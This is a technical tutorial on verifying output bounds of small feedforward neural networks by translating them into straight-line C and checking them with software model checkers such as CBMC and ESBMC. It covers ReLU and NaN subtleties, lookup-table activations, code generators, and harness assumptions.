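# Checking a Small Neural Network's Output Bounds by Writing It as a C Program

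## What it means to prove an output bound

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by repeating multiplications, additions and a simple non-linear operation many times. Once training has fixed its constants, a programmer can write the network as a short C program and leave the inputs unspecified. A software model checker can then search all executions of the program for one that violates a stated condition. If the condition is a limit on the output, the checker tries to prove that the limit holds for every permitted input, or to find an input that breaks it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces interest in proofs about neural networks to networks that act as controllers in autonomous systems.

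### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds up the products and one more constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. In a feedforward network, each layer passes its results only to later layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases, and verification starts after training, when they are fixed.

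Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, use a network with two inputs as an example. With the inputs named x and y, it is

a = ReLU(2x − 3y)
b = ReLU(x + 4y)
out = a + b

The network has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) with two neurons, a and b. Neuron a has weights 2 and −3, neuron b has weights 1 and 4, and all biases are zero. The output neuron only adds the outputs of a and b. Applying a ReLU to the sum would change nothing, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is never negative.

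Suppose that x and y each lie between 0 and 1. Three inputs give the following values:

| x | y | 2x − 3y | a | x + 4y | b | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the bottom row the ReLU makes a difference: without it, a would be −1 and the output 4.

None of these outputs exceeds 5, but proving that no output can exceed 5 requires an argument that covers every input. For a network this small, the argument is short. Since x and y are not negative, neither is x + 4y, so b is always x + 4y. Where 2x ≤ 3y, a is zero and the output is x + 4y, which is at most 5. Where 2x > 3y, the output is (2x − 3y) + (x + 4y) = 3x + y. In this case y is less than 2x/3, so the output is less than 11x/3 and therefore less than 3.67. The output therefore never exceeds 5, and because the input (1, 1) gives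 exactly 5, no smaller upper bound is possible.

That is a complete proof, and it covers infinitely many inputs in a few lines. But every ReLU can either pass its value on or cut it to zero, so each additional one may double the number of cases. A hundred ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is why a tool would be useful.

### The bound as a safety property

Sena and colleagues write the kind of statement to be proved as

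x ∈ H ⟹ f(x) ∈ G

Here x is the whole list of inputs, f is the network, H is an input region, and G is an output region. The formula means that for every input in H, the output lies in G. This is a safety property, a statement that the system never leaves a set of acceptable states. An output bound is the simplest case, in which G is an interval. For the example network, H is the square in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and G is the interval from 0 to 5.

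The property applies only to inputs in H. The example network returns 7 for x = 2 and y = 1, but this does not violate the bound of 5 because H excludes x = 2. The usefulness of the proof therefore depends on the choice of H.

Many other requirements fit the same form. In image classification, robustness means that the network assigns the same class to every picture within a small distance of a given one. An older example comes from ACAS Xu, a network that models an aircraft controller. It reads five measurements of an approaching aircraft, including distance, angles and speeds, and returns one of five advisories. Its engineers formulated nine properties. One of them, which Cordeiro and colleagues quote, requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing in. Such properties constrain only the network's inputs and outputs, so nobody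 has to know what individual neurons do, which is usually unknown.

A counterexample to a safety property is an input x that lies in H while f(x) lies outside G. A single counterexample refutes the property, so proving the property requires showing that none exists.

### What a million tests leave open

A tester looks for counterexamples by trying inputs, which works well when counterexamples are common. If a tester runs the example network on a million random inputs, the largest output will typically be near 4.997. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the output never exceeds 4.9999. The inputs that break this bound fill a triangle next to the corner (1, 1) that covers only 1.25 billionths of the square, so a million random inputs have about one chance in 800 of landing in it even once. Trying the corners would reveal the violation here, but in a network with more layers, the highest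 output may occur at an interior point that a tester would have no particular reason to try.

One can instead prove a bound by running the network on every possible input. C's ordinary `float` type has 32 bits, so a single input has about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns. Rust's developers note in the language's source code that one of their tests over every 32-bit pattern takes about an hour, and that the same test is infeasible for larger floating-point types. Exhaustive testing is therefore a practical way to prove a bound for a network with a single input. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, did this for 16 networks that they had trained to imitate a polynomial. They ran each network on every 32-bit value between −2 and 3 and found the exact input at which its output differs most from the polynomial.

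Testing every input becomes impractical when the network has two inputs. The bit patterns of non-negative floats are in numerical order, so subtracting the pattern for 0 from the pattern for 1 gives the number of values from 0 up to but not including 1. The web page *floating points between zero and one* gives this number as 1,065,353,216. The example network takes two such values, which makes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs. Testing them all at 4.3 billion an hour would take some 30,000 years, and a third input would multiply that time by about a billion. A million tests would cover roughly one pair in a trillion.

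For a set of 18 networks with two to four inputs, Manino and colleagues drew 10 million random inputs per network and treated the largest output they saw as a lower bound on the true maximum. This was enough to write down bounds they knew to be false, but sampling could not give them bounds they knew to be true. For those, they relied on the architecture of these networks, which guarantees that the output never changes by more than the distance the input has moved. From this they could calculate an upper bound on the output.

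### Verdicts and counterexamples

A software model checker works symbolically. It treats the program's inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and looks for values that would make the program violate the condition, rather than running the program on one input after another. It returns one of three verdicts: safe (the condition always holds), unsafe (the condition can fail), or inconclusive (the tool did not determine which).

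Tools use different words for these verdicts. CBMC (C Bounded Model Checker), a widely used checker for C, prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" or "VERIFICATION FAILED". SV-COMP, the yearly competition of such tools, uses TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports 61 verifiers for C and 36,402 tasks with C programs in the competition. Under the rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, UNKNOWN also covers a tool that crashes, exceeds its time limit or runs out of memory. An inconclusive verdict is therefore no evidence for or against the bound, and often means only that the problem was too big for the machine.

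When a checker finds a program unsafe, it returns a counterexample, which consists of concrete input values and usually a trace of the execution that leads from them to the violation. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) gives an example for a short, correct-looking function that computes the absolute value of an integer by returning x if x is not negative and −x otherwise. When CBMC checks the function for arithmetic overflow, it reports a failure and prints the input −2147483648. This is the smallest 32-bit signed integer, and its negation does not fit because the largest is 2147483647. Only one input in 4.3 billion triggers the fault, so a random test would almost surely miss it, but CBMC's solver took only about four milliseconds.

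For the example network, the tool would report a false bound such as out ≤ 4 as unsafe and give a pair of inputs that violates it, such as x = 0.5, y = 1, where the output is 4.5. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that pair. There is no check this easy for a safe verdict, so accepting one means trusting the tool.

### The method in four steps

To put a network's output bound before a model checker, one writes a program with four parts.

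1. The inputs, x and y, become variables with nondeterministic values. The checker must treat such a variable as possibly holding any value of its type.
2. An assumption restricts them. It tells the checker to ignore every execution in which a condition is false, here the condition that x and y both lie between 0 and 1. This is the region H.
3. The network's own code computes a, b and out from x and y.
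4. An assertion states the bound. It is a condition that must be true whenever execution reaches it, here that out lies between 0 and 5. This is the region G.

Everything except the network's code usually goes in a small `main()` function called the harness. The checker then looks for values of x and y that satisfy the assumption but break the assertion. If there are none, the bound holds for all 10¹⁸ pairs, and the checker should report "safe" without trying each one.

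None of these steps is specific to neural networks, and the tools predate this use. CBMC was built for ordinary C programs, and developers have used it on the Linux kernel. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009) describes a checker that uses CBMC's front end and passes the resulting formulas to SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula over numbers, bit-vectors or arrays has a solution. ESBMC, the checker used in most of the work on networks, belongs to the same family of tools. In *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA*, Sena, Bessa and colleagues (2019) applied a version of it to networks written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for computing on graphics processors. They left the pixel values of a 5 × 5 image unspecified, assumed that the image was close to a known letter, and asserted that the network still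 recognised the letter. The checker found 28 images that the network got wrong. Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, extended this to fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of binary digits after the point. Their runs took a median of around 46 hours. The 2021 paper by Sena and colleagues moved to plain C and verified networks with hundreds of neurons in under an hour. A public benchmark, NeuroCodeBench, followed in 2023, and according to *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) it joined SV-COMP's official tasks that November.

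### Why the code and not the formula

The hand proof above was about a formula, and dedicated network verifiers, which are built only for neural networks, usually reason about the formula too. But a controller runs compiled code, often on a microcontroller, a small cheap computer built into a device. Code rounds its numbers and reads and writes memory, so it can have faults that a formula cannot. Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, point to arithmetic overflows and invalid memory accesses, which can make a network return wrong results, expose sensitive data or corrupt the system it runs on. Manino and colleagues (2025) note that one type conversion error in conventional software destroyed a $370 million rocket in flight, and another, in an air-defence missile, led to soldiers' deaths. A solver that receives only a hand-written model in real or integer arithmetic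 cannot find such a fault because, as Sena and colleagues argued in 2020, bit-level operations have no counterpart in that arithmetic.

Microcontroller code also suits the checkers. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual libraries for training networks, spread a computation over several languages and layers of interpretation that a C checker cannot analyze. Converters such as onnx2c and keras2c turn a trained network into standalone C, so the checker has all the source code.

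One could also prove the bound for the formula and then prove separately that it carries over to the implementation. Cordeiro and colleagues consider this equally acceptable, and it may be more realistic for larger networks. Software verifiers time out more often than dedicated network verifiers, as Manino and colleagues note, so checking the code directly is for now a method for small networks.

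## Writing the network as straight-line C code

A trained feedforward network is a fixed list of multiplications, additions and activation functions, so translating it into C is mostly copying. The resulting code is straight-line, meaning that it runs once from top to bottom without loops or recursion, and each ReLU becomes a conditional expression.

### From weights to code

The weights and biases become constants. Each neuron gets a line that multiplies and adds, each ReLU gets a line of its own, and the last step computes the output. For the example network this gives:

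```c
static const float W[2][2] = { {2.0f, -3.0f},
                               {1.0f,  4.0f} };
static const float bias[2] = {  0.0f,  0.0f  };

float network(float x, float y)
{
    float ua = W[0][0] * x + W[0][1] * y + bias[0];
    float ub = W[1][0] * x + W[1][1] * y + bias[1];
    float a = ua < 0.0f ? 0.0f : ua;
    float b = ub < 0.0f ? 0.0f : ub;
    float out = a + b;
    return out;
}
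```

The first row of `W` holds the weights of neuron a, and the second row holds those of neuron b. `W` is declared `const`, so the program cannot change the weights, and the checker can use the values 2, −3, 1 and 4 instead of unknowns. The suffix `f` makes each number a 32-bit `float`. C would convert a plain `2.0` to `float` in these arrays anyway, but in a formula such as `2.0 * x` it would treat `2.0` as a 64-bit `double` and multiply in that type, which rounds differently.

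The lines for `ua` and `ub` compute each neuron's weighted sum plus its bias. The expression `ua < 0.0f ? 0.0f : ua` is 0 if `ua` is negative and `ua` otherwise, which is the ReLU. The output neuron has weights 1 and 1 and no bias, so its line adds `a` and `b`. For x = 1 and y = 1, `ua` is −1 and `ub` is 5, so `a` is 0, `b` is 5 and the function returns 5, as in the calculation by hand.

A mistake in one of these lines changes what the checker proves. To show how a checker simplifies code, Sena and colleagues print a small C program with the same two neurons, but its output line computes 3x + y directly from the inputs. That equals a + b only when neither ReLU has a negative input. For x = y = 1, the program gives 4 and the network gives 5. The program asserts that its output is at most 4, which holds for the program but not for the network. Running a few inputs through both the C code and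 the original network will catch most mistakes of this kind.

### The same layer as a loop

Beyond a few neurons nobody wants to write out every product, so most network code uses loops. This function uses the same constants and computes the same output:

```c
float network_loop(float x, float y)
{
    const float in[2] = {x, y};
    float h[2];
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {        /* neurons */
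        float u = 0.0f;
        for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++)      /* inputs */
            u += W[i][j] * in[j];
        u += bias[i];
        h[i] = u < 0.0f ? 0.0f : u;
    }
    return h[0] + h[1];
}
```

Unrolling a loop means writing out its body once for each pass, with the counters replaced by their values. The two loops then become:

```c
float u0 = 0.0f;
u0 += W[0][0] * x;
u0 += W[0][1] * y;
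u0 += bias[0];
float h0 = u0 < 0.0f ? 0.0f : u0;

float u1 = 0.0f;
u1 += W[1][0] * x;
u1 += W[1][1] * y;
u1 += bias[1];
float h1 = u1 < 0.0f ? 0.0f : u1;
```

The two versions are equivalent because the number of passes does not depend on the inputs. For any x and y, the loops perform the same four multiplications and the same additions in the same order. The order has to stay the same because changing it can change how floating-point sums round. A loop that ran until some value stopped changing might not be possible to unroll, because no fixed number of copies may be enough for every input. Even a recurrent network, which feeds its results back in as inputs, can be unrolled if the number of rounds is fixed. The benchmark by Manino and colleagues includes recurrent networks with one to four rounds.

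Sena and colleagues can describe feedforward network code as free of loops in this sense, although their own C function for a single neuron contains one. That function first compares the number of weights with the number of inputs and, if they differ, returns 0 without reporting an error. A network with such a mismatch would produce zeros, so any output bound that allows zero might hold only because of the mismatch.

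Unrolled code gets long quickly. One layer in the benchmark has 168 neurons with 21 inputs each, so it needs 3,528 multiplications. Source files for such networks therefore keep their loops, and the checker unrolls them.

### Ways to write a ReLU

C offers several ways to write a ReLU. They all return the same value on ordinary numbers but differ on some special floating-point values, which include negative zero, the infinities and NaN ("not a number"). Negative zero compares as equal to zero but carries a minus sign. Plus and minus infinity are the usual results when a number grows too large for its type. NaN results from operations without a meaningful answer, such as infinity minus infinity, and every comparison of the form `u < 0` or `u > 0` is false when `u` is NaN.

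| u | `u < 0 ? 0 : u` or `if (u < 0) u = 0;` | `u > 0 ? u : 0` | `fmaxf(u, 0)` | `u * (u > 0)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0 |
| −0 | −0 | 0 | 0 or −0 | −0 |
| NaN | NaN | 0 | 0 | NaN |
| −∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 | NaN |

If u is NaN, the conditional `u < 0 ? 0 : u` evaluates to NaN, because the comparison is false and the expression takes the value u. The reversed form, `u > 0 ? u : 0`, evaluates to 0, because its comparison is also false. The `if` statement behaves like the first conditional.

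`fmaxf` is the C library function that returns the larger of two floats. According to the C reference page *fmax, fmaxf, fmaxl*, if one argument is NaN, the function returns the other, so a ReLU written this way turns NaN into 0. The function also need not distinguish +0 from −0 (same page), so the table leaves that entry open. According to FreeBSD's manual page for the function, revised in April 2026, returning +0 rather than −0 is not portable and may not survive compiler optimisation. The newer C function `fmaximum` returns NaN if either argument is NaN and treats +0 as larger than −0 (GNU, *Miscellaneous FP arithmetic functions*).

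In the multiplication, C evaluates the comparison `(u > 0)` as 1 if true and 0 if false. This works for finite numbers, apart from the sign of zero, but minus infinity becomes NaN instead of 0 because infinity times zero is NaN. It also gives the checker an extra multiplication to analyze, with little benefit.

Published ReLU implementations differ in how they handle NaN. Sena and colleagues use the conditional that passes NaN on, while Böing, Howar and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, use the one that turns it into 0. Manino and colleagues define the ReLU as "0 if x < 0, x otherwise" but implement it as `fmaxf(x, 0.0f)`, which matches the definition for real numbers but not for NaN.

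For the example network with inputs between 0 and 1, none of this affects the bound. `ua` stays between −3 and 2 and `ub` between 0 and 5, so neither infinity nor NaN can occur, and the sign of a zero doesn't affect a comparison with 5. The choice matters outside that input range. If x and y are both 3 × 10³⁸, close to the largest `float`, then 2x overflows to infinity and −3y to minus infinity, so their sum is NaN. The network then returns NaN with the first conditional and infinity with `fmaxf`. A NaN input, perhaps from a broken sensor, is worse because the version with `fmaxf` returns 0, which looks like a valid output.

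It follows that the ReLU in the checked program should be the one in the deployed program, down to the direction of the comparison.

Some networks clip their neurons on both sides, most often with min(max(u, 0), 6). In C this takes a second conditional:

```c
float r = u < 0.0f ? 0.0f : (u > 6.0f ? 6.0f : u);
```

Clipping at 6 would change nothing in the example network, because a never exceeds 2 and b never exceeds 5 on the permitted inputs. In other networks it can make a bound easy to prove. For example, the sum of two clipped neurons lies between 0 and 12 for all inputs that do not lead to NaN. With the library functions, the result for NaN depends on the order of the two steps. `fminf(fmaxf(u, 0), 6)` turns NaN into 0, while `fmaxf(fminf(u, 6), 0)` turns it into 6, although the two expressions are equal for every real u.

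### Paths and conditional values

A ReLU written as an `if` statement creates a branch in the program. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) translates a ReLU network into a program with an if/else for every ReLU, so each combination of active and inactive ReLUs corresponds to a path through the program. Symbolic execution follows a path using symbols in place of input values and collects the conditions under which an input takes that path. On each path, the network's output is a linear function of its input.

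Each of the example network's two ReLUs either passes its input on or cuts it to zero, which gives four combinations, called activation patterns. On the permitted inputs the code never cuts b to zero, so only two patterns can occur. These are the two cases in the proof by hand.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, and a tool that works path by path may have to consider all of them. The 2018 paper selects paths of interest, such as those that particular training images take. This is useful for studying a network's behaviour around those images, but an output bound has to hold on every path that a permitted input can take.

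Böing and colleagues measured how long it takes to go through all the paths. Their smaller network has 19 ReLUs and thus 524,288 paths, and generating all of them before checking which ones an input can take proved infeasible. Many paths are impossible. For example, two ReLUs can never both be positive if one receives an input times some weight and the other receives the same input times the negated weight. Discarding impossible paths after each layer made the problem tractable. For a second network, with 38 ReLUs, this took 15 hours, and checking one property on the remaining paths took another 5 minutes and 25 seconds.

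The alternative is to keep a single path and treat the ReLU as a value that depends on a condition. The line for `a` then adds one statement to the checker's formula, that a equals 0 if ua < 0 and ua otherwise. A hundred ReLUs add a hundred such statements instead of multiplying the number of paths by 2¹⁰⁰. The solver may still have to split cases, but it can rule out many combinations at once. When Böing and colleagues gave solvers the whole 38-ReLU network at once, MathSAT settled the property in 43 minutes, while the more widely used Z3 needed more than five days. The path-by-path method could still be faster for checking many properties of one network, because the list of paths is reusable. If every property took as long as this one, its total time would drop below MathSAT's at about the 24th property.

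Writing `?:` instead of `if` does not guarantee a single path. Bounded model checkers such as CBMC and ESBMC merge the two branches of an `if` into a conditional value anyway. Some path-by-path tools work on compiled code, and the compiler may turn either form into a branch or a single instruction that selects a value.

One can also simplify the network before giving it to a checker. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) executes a ReLU network symbolically and simplifies the path condition and the linear formula at every step. In its worked example, a small network for the exclusive-or function, one path shrinks to a single condition, x₁ − x₂ > 0, and a single formula, x₁ − x₂. Doing the same to the example network, for inputs between 0 and 1, leaves one line:

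```c
return 2.0f * x >= 3.0f * y ? 3.0f * x + y : x + 4.0f * y;
```

The simplified version computes the same function over the real numbers, and its bound is much easier to see. But it does the arithmetic in a different order from the original code and so may round differently, which means a proof about it may not hold for the original. The exponential growth also remains, since a full simplification can need a separate formula for every possible pattern. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes full expansion as infeasible even for medium-size networks and expands only the parts that a given question requires.

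### Sigmoid and tanh as lookup tables

Conditionals can express any activation function made of straight pieces, but the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and tanh have no straight pieces. The sigmoid maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh to a value between −1 and 1. C code normally computes them with library functions such as `expf` and `tanhf`, which many checkers support only partly. Sena and colleagues replace these functions with lookup tables of values precomputed at evenly spaced points.

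The number of points follows from how steep the function is. Suppose the table covers an interval of length L with N points, including both ends. Neighbouring points are then L/(N − 1) apart, so moving an input to a neighbouring point shifts it by at most that much. If the function's slope is never steeper than λ, its value changes by at most λL/(N − 1). To keep this error within a tolerance ε, the table needs

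N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε

The sigmoid's slope is steepest at 0, where it is 0.25. Below −20 and above 20 the curve is almost flat, so a single value on each side is enough there. Between them, L = 40 and λ = 0.25, and for a tolerance of ε = 0.01 the formula gives N = 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1001. The points are 0.04 apart, so there are 25 of them per unit:

```c
float sigmoid_table(float u)   /* table[1001] holds the values */
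{
    if (u <= -20.0f) return table[0];
    if (u >=  20.0f) return table[1000];
    return table[(int)((u + 20.0f) * 25.0f)];
}
```

The conversion to `int` drops the fraction, so the function uses the nearest point below u. Rounding to the nearest point would halve the largest error. For tanh, whose steepest slope is 1, the same tolerance requires 2001 points on the interval from −10 to 10. If the input is NaN, both comparisons fail and the code reaches the last line, which converts NaN to an integer. C does not define the result of that conversion.

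If the device uses the table, the table is part of the network and the proof covers it. If the device calls `expf` instead, every activation in the checked program may be off by up to ε, and the bound needs a margin. Suppose ε is 0.01 and an output neuron adds up ten sigmoids from a single hidden layer, with weights between −1 and 1. The neuron's result can be off by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so a proof that the output stays below 5 with the table guarantees only that the device's output stays below 5.1, ignoring rounding error. In deeper networks, later weights can enlarge the error further. A finer table reduces the margin but takes more memory.

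### Converting larger networks

For a network with thousands of weights, a code generator writes the C code. The training library's own code can't be used instead, partly because it mixes languages. Conlin, Erickson and colleagues (2021) note in *Keras2c* that calling such libraries from C can mean linking to millions of lines of code, and nearly all of that code is unrelated to the network being checked. Manino and colleagues add that PyTorch and TensorFlow behave inconsistently across computing platforms, so there would be no single fixed computation to check.

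onnx2c starts from a file in ONNX, an exchange format that both PyTorch and TensorFlow can export. Its documentation, which the software index ecosyste.ms reproduces, says that the generated code fits in a single C file, sets aside all its memory at compile time and needs no library except C's standard maths functions. All of this suits a checker. The network ends up in a function named `entry()`, which the rest of the program calls. The documentation also recommends the compiler option `-ffast-math` for speed, and here a user who wants a proof should be careful. The option allows the compiler to reorder additions and to assume that NaN never occurs, so the compiled program may no longer compute what the checked source says.

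keras2c does the same job for models from Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface. It extracts the weights, sorts the layers so that each comes after the layers it depends on, and writes a C function that calls them in that order. The code for the layers themselves is a library of about 1,500 lines with one function per layer type. The generator also produces a test program that compares the C version with the original, by default on ten random inputs. At the DIII-D fusion facility in San Diego, control software runs a keras2c network with 45,485 parameters in about 1.7 milliseconds.

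Such code is less direct than the hand-written function above. The keras2c function for an ordinary layer reads the sizes of its arrays from data structures, branches on the number of dimensions and receives the activation function as a pointer. All of these have known values once the network is fixed, but the checker has to work them out. For large models, keras2c can also store the weights in separate files and load them at run time. That option is unsuitable here because the weights would be missing from the code being checked.

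If the device runs the generated C code, the proven bound holds even if the conversion introduced a mistake, because the checker analysed that same code. The mistake may still make the code less accurate than the trained network, and the comparison on random inputs is meant to catch this.

Generators support only some kinds of network. onnx2c supports 91 of ONNX's 166 operations at least partly. Manino and colleagues had to replace the usual step function in one group of networks with smoother activations because of keras2c. In aviation, *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) used onnx2c and another generator, ACETONE. Both keep the trained model's 32-bit floats, but neither could translate the ONNX operation for LSTM layers, which are recurrent, so the researchers rebuilt the LSTM network by hand in another tool. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for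 multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes ACETONE as producing certifiable code for aircraft systems, and extends it to generate parallel code for several processor cores. The single-core version is the better starting point for the method described here, because parallel code no longer has one fixed order of execution.

The last step is to merge everything into one file, as SV-COMP requires. Manino and colleagues keep the network separate from the harness because several properties often concern the same network. A script joins the harness, the network, any library code and the declarations of the checker's special functions. The GCC compiler's preprocessor inserts the contents of the standard header files, and the script removes annotations that only GCC understands. Finally, they compile the merged file with simple stand-ins for the special functions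 to check that it is still valid C.

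## Nondeterministic inputs and the assumptions that restrict them

A test calls the network with two particular numbers, but a proof has to call it with variables that stand for every permitted number. C has no such variables, so checkers add two functions to the language. One creates an input without a fixed value, and the other restricts the values that input can take.

### What "nondeterministic" means

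A nondeterministic `float` may hold any of the type's 4.3 billion bit patterns, including the negative numbers, both infinities and NaN, and the checker must consider them all. According to the *Nondeterminism* page of CBMC's CProver manual, the program may follow any computation that results from any choice of inputs.

A nondeterministic value is different from a random number. A call to `rand()` produces one value per run, and a tester learns only about that value. A nondeterministic value also differs from a probability distribution, because no value is more or less likely than another. To a checker, a single input that breaks a bound makes the program unsafe, however rare such inputs are, so an unsafe verdict doesn't show how often the bound would fail in use.

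An uninitialised C variable, such as `x` after `float x;`, has no defined value, and some checkers treat it as if it could hold any value. An old CBMC manual that Debian distributes, for example, uses a plain `int x;` as the unknown input. But reading such a variable can be undefined behaviour, which means that the C standard places no requirement on what the program does next. A compiler may, for instance, use two different values for two reads of the same variable. A checker may also treat the read itself as a fault. CBMC's companion tool goto-instrument has an experimental option, `--uninitialized-check`, that adds checks for such reads, according to ManKier's *goto-instrument* page.

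SV-COMP avoids the problem with special functions such as `__VERIFIER_nondet_float()`. Tools may assume that this function declares an uninitialised `float` and returns it, but under the rules its intended meaning is an arbitrary `float` value. Manino and colleagues explain that competition programs may not otherwise rely on undefined behaviour.

The spellings differ between tools:

| | Nondeterministic `float` | Assumption |
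|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP | `__VERIFIER_nondet_float()` | `__VERIFIER_assume(c)` |
| ESBMC | `nondet_float()` | `__ESBMC_assume(c)` |
| CBMC | `nondet_float()`, declared by the user without a body | `__CPROVER_assume(c)` |

Functions for other types, such as `nondet_int()`, work the same way. The examples below use the competition's function names because Manino and colleagues ran eight checkers, including ESBMC and CBMC, on files that use them.

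Each call to `__VERIFIER_nondet_float()` returns a new unknown value. The line `__VERIFIER_assume(__VERIFIER_nondet_float() <= 1.0f)` therefore has no effect on `x`, because it restricts a separate value that the program then discards. The program has to store the value in a variable first and then restrict that variable.

### What an assumption does

The tools' documentation describes the effect of a false assumption in three ways. Under SV-COMP's rules, the assume function loops forever. ESBMC's *Modeling with Non-determinism* says that the tool ignores the current execution, and the CProver manual says that the execution aborts without failure. For an output bound, the three are equivalent because the execution never reaches the assertion. The property then holds vacuously for that execution, that is, only because there is nothing to check.

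An ordinary `if` statement that returns early would have the same effect here. An assertion would not, because the checker reports a false assertion as a violation but ignores cases where an assumption is false.

Position matters, because an assumption affects only the assertions that come after it. The old manual has this example:

```c
x = nondet_uint();
assert(x == 100);
__CPROVER_assume(x == 100);
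```

The assertion fails because x can still be any unsigned integer when execution reaches it, and the later assumption does not undo the failure. In a harness, the assumptions therefore go after the code that creates the inputs and before the call to the network.

### The box for the example network

For the running network, the inputs and their range look like this:

```c
int main(void)
{
    float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
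    float y = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    __VERIFIER_assume(x >= 0.0f && x <= 1.0f);
    __VERIFIER_assume(y >= 0.0f && y <= 1.0f);
    float out = network(x, y);
    /* the assertion about out goes here */
    return 0;
}
```

Each assumption keeps about a quarter of the bit patterns, namely the values from 0 to 1 and negative zero.

The same two comparisons also exclude the special values. Infinity is greater than 1, minus infinity is less than 0, and both comparisons are false for NaN. Whether NaN is excluded depends on how the condition is written, though. The version `!(x < 0.0f || x > 1.0f)` is equivalent for ordinary numbers but allows NaN, because both inner comparisons are false and the negation makes the whole condition true. The mathematical notation `0.0f <= x <= 1.0f` restricts nothing, because C evaluates the left comparison first and then checks whether its result, which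 is always 0 or 1, is at most 1.

Without the assumptions, the checker would report the bound of 5 as unsafe. It might return x = 2 and y = 1, where the output is 7, or a NaN, which violates any assertion of the form `out >= 0.0f && out <= 5.0f`. These counterexamples would be valid, but they fall outside the inputs the bound was meant to cover.

Some bounds, such as the one on the sum of two clipped neurons, require no assumption about the input range, but NaN must still be excluded. Manino and colleagues similarly use C's `isnan` and `isinf` to exclude NaN and infinity when checking a property of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), that should hold for all numbers. Excluding these inputs may not be enough for a whole network, because very large finite inputs can still produce a NaN inside it. CBMC can search for such cases with `--nan-check` and `--float-overflow-check`, which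 ManKier's *cbmc* page lists as options that check floating-point operations for NaN and infinity.

Sena and colleagues warn in a footnote that rounding the constants in an assumption can break the intended condition. The limits 0 and 1 are exact in binary, but 0.1 is not. In `x <= 0.1`, C treats the constant as a 64-bit `double`. The `float` nearest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, slightly more than that constant, so the assumption excludes it. If a device stores 0.1 in a `float` and passes it to the network, the proof does not cover that input. Writing `0.1f` fixes this. Where there is doubt, the range should be slightly too wide, since a proof for a larger region also covers any smaller region inside it.

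### Regions of other shapes

The square above is a box, meaning that each input has its own lower and upper limit, independent of the others. Most published properties use boxes. Sena and colleagues test a network that classifies iris flowers from four measurements. For each of three species, they take a central point and build nine boxes around it, with sizes from 1% to 50% of each measurement's maximum range. A property can also fix some of the inputs. In one group of benchmarks, Manino and colleagues give a network d inputs, leave the first d/2 − 1 nondeterministic between −1 and 1, and set the rest to 1. These networks should restore a pattern of ones when fewer than half of its entries are wrong.

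A region around an image is usually a box as well, although the definition looks different. Sena and colleagues take a 5 × 5 picture of the letter A and permit every picture x with

max |xᵢ − Aᵢ| ≤ 80

where i runs over the 25 pixels. This is a ball in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two pictures by the pixel that differs most. If the largest difference is at most 80, then every difference is, so the condition splits into 25 separate ranges:

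```c
for (int i = 0; i < 25; i++) {
    pixel[i] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    __VERIFIER_assume(pixel[i] >= A[i] - 80.0f &&
                      pixel[i] <= A[i] + 80.0f);
}
```

A single assumption about `pixel[k]`, where k is nondeterministic, cannot replace the loop. The CProver manual warns that nondeterminism in an assumption does not mean "for all k". The checker may set k = 3 and restrict only that pixel, leaving pixel 4 free to take any value and violate the assertion.

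For long arrays, SV-COMP has a function, `__VERIFIER_nondet_memory`, that makes a block of memory nondeterministic in one call. Beyer and Strejček report that the 2026 competition introduced it and that the next one will include more tasks that use it, to encourage tools to support it. The function replaces only the first line of the loop body, and the program still needs the assumptions that restrict the ranges.

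Euclidean distance gives a round region instead. The sum of the squared differences must be at most r², and squaring unknowns is harder for a solver than comparing them with constants. Sena and colleagues note that boxes tend to verify faster. Proving the property on a box around the ball also proves it for the ball. In high dimensions, though, the property on the box is a much stronger claim, since a ball in 25 dimensions fills less than a ten-billionth of the box around it. If the proof on the box fails, the counterexample may well lie outside the ball, in which case it doesn't disprove the original property.

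An assumption accepts any condition that C can express, so it can also link inputs to each other. Suppose x and y are two shares of one tank and can never add up to more than 1:

```c
__VERIFIER_assume(x + y <= 1.0f);
```

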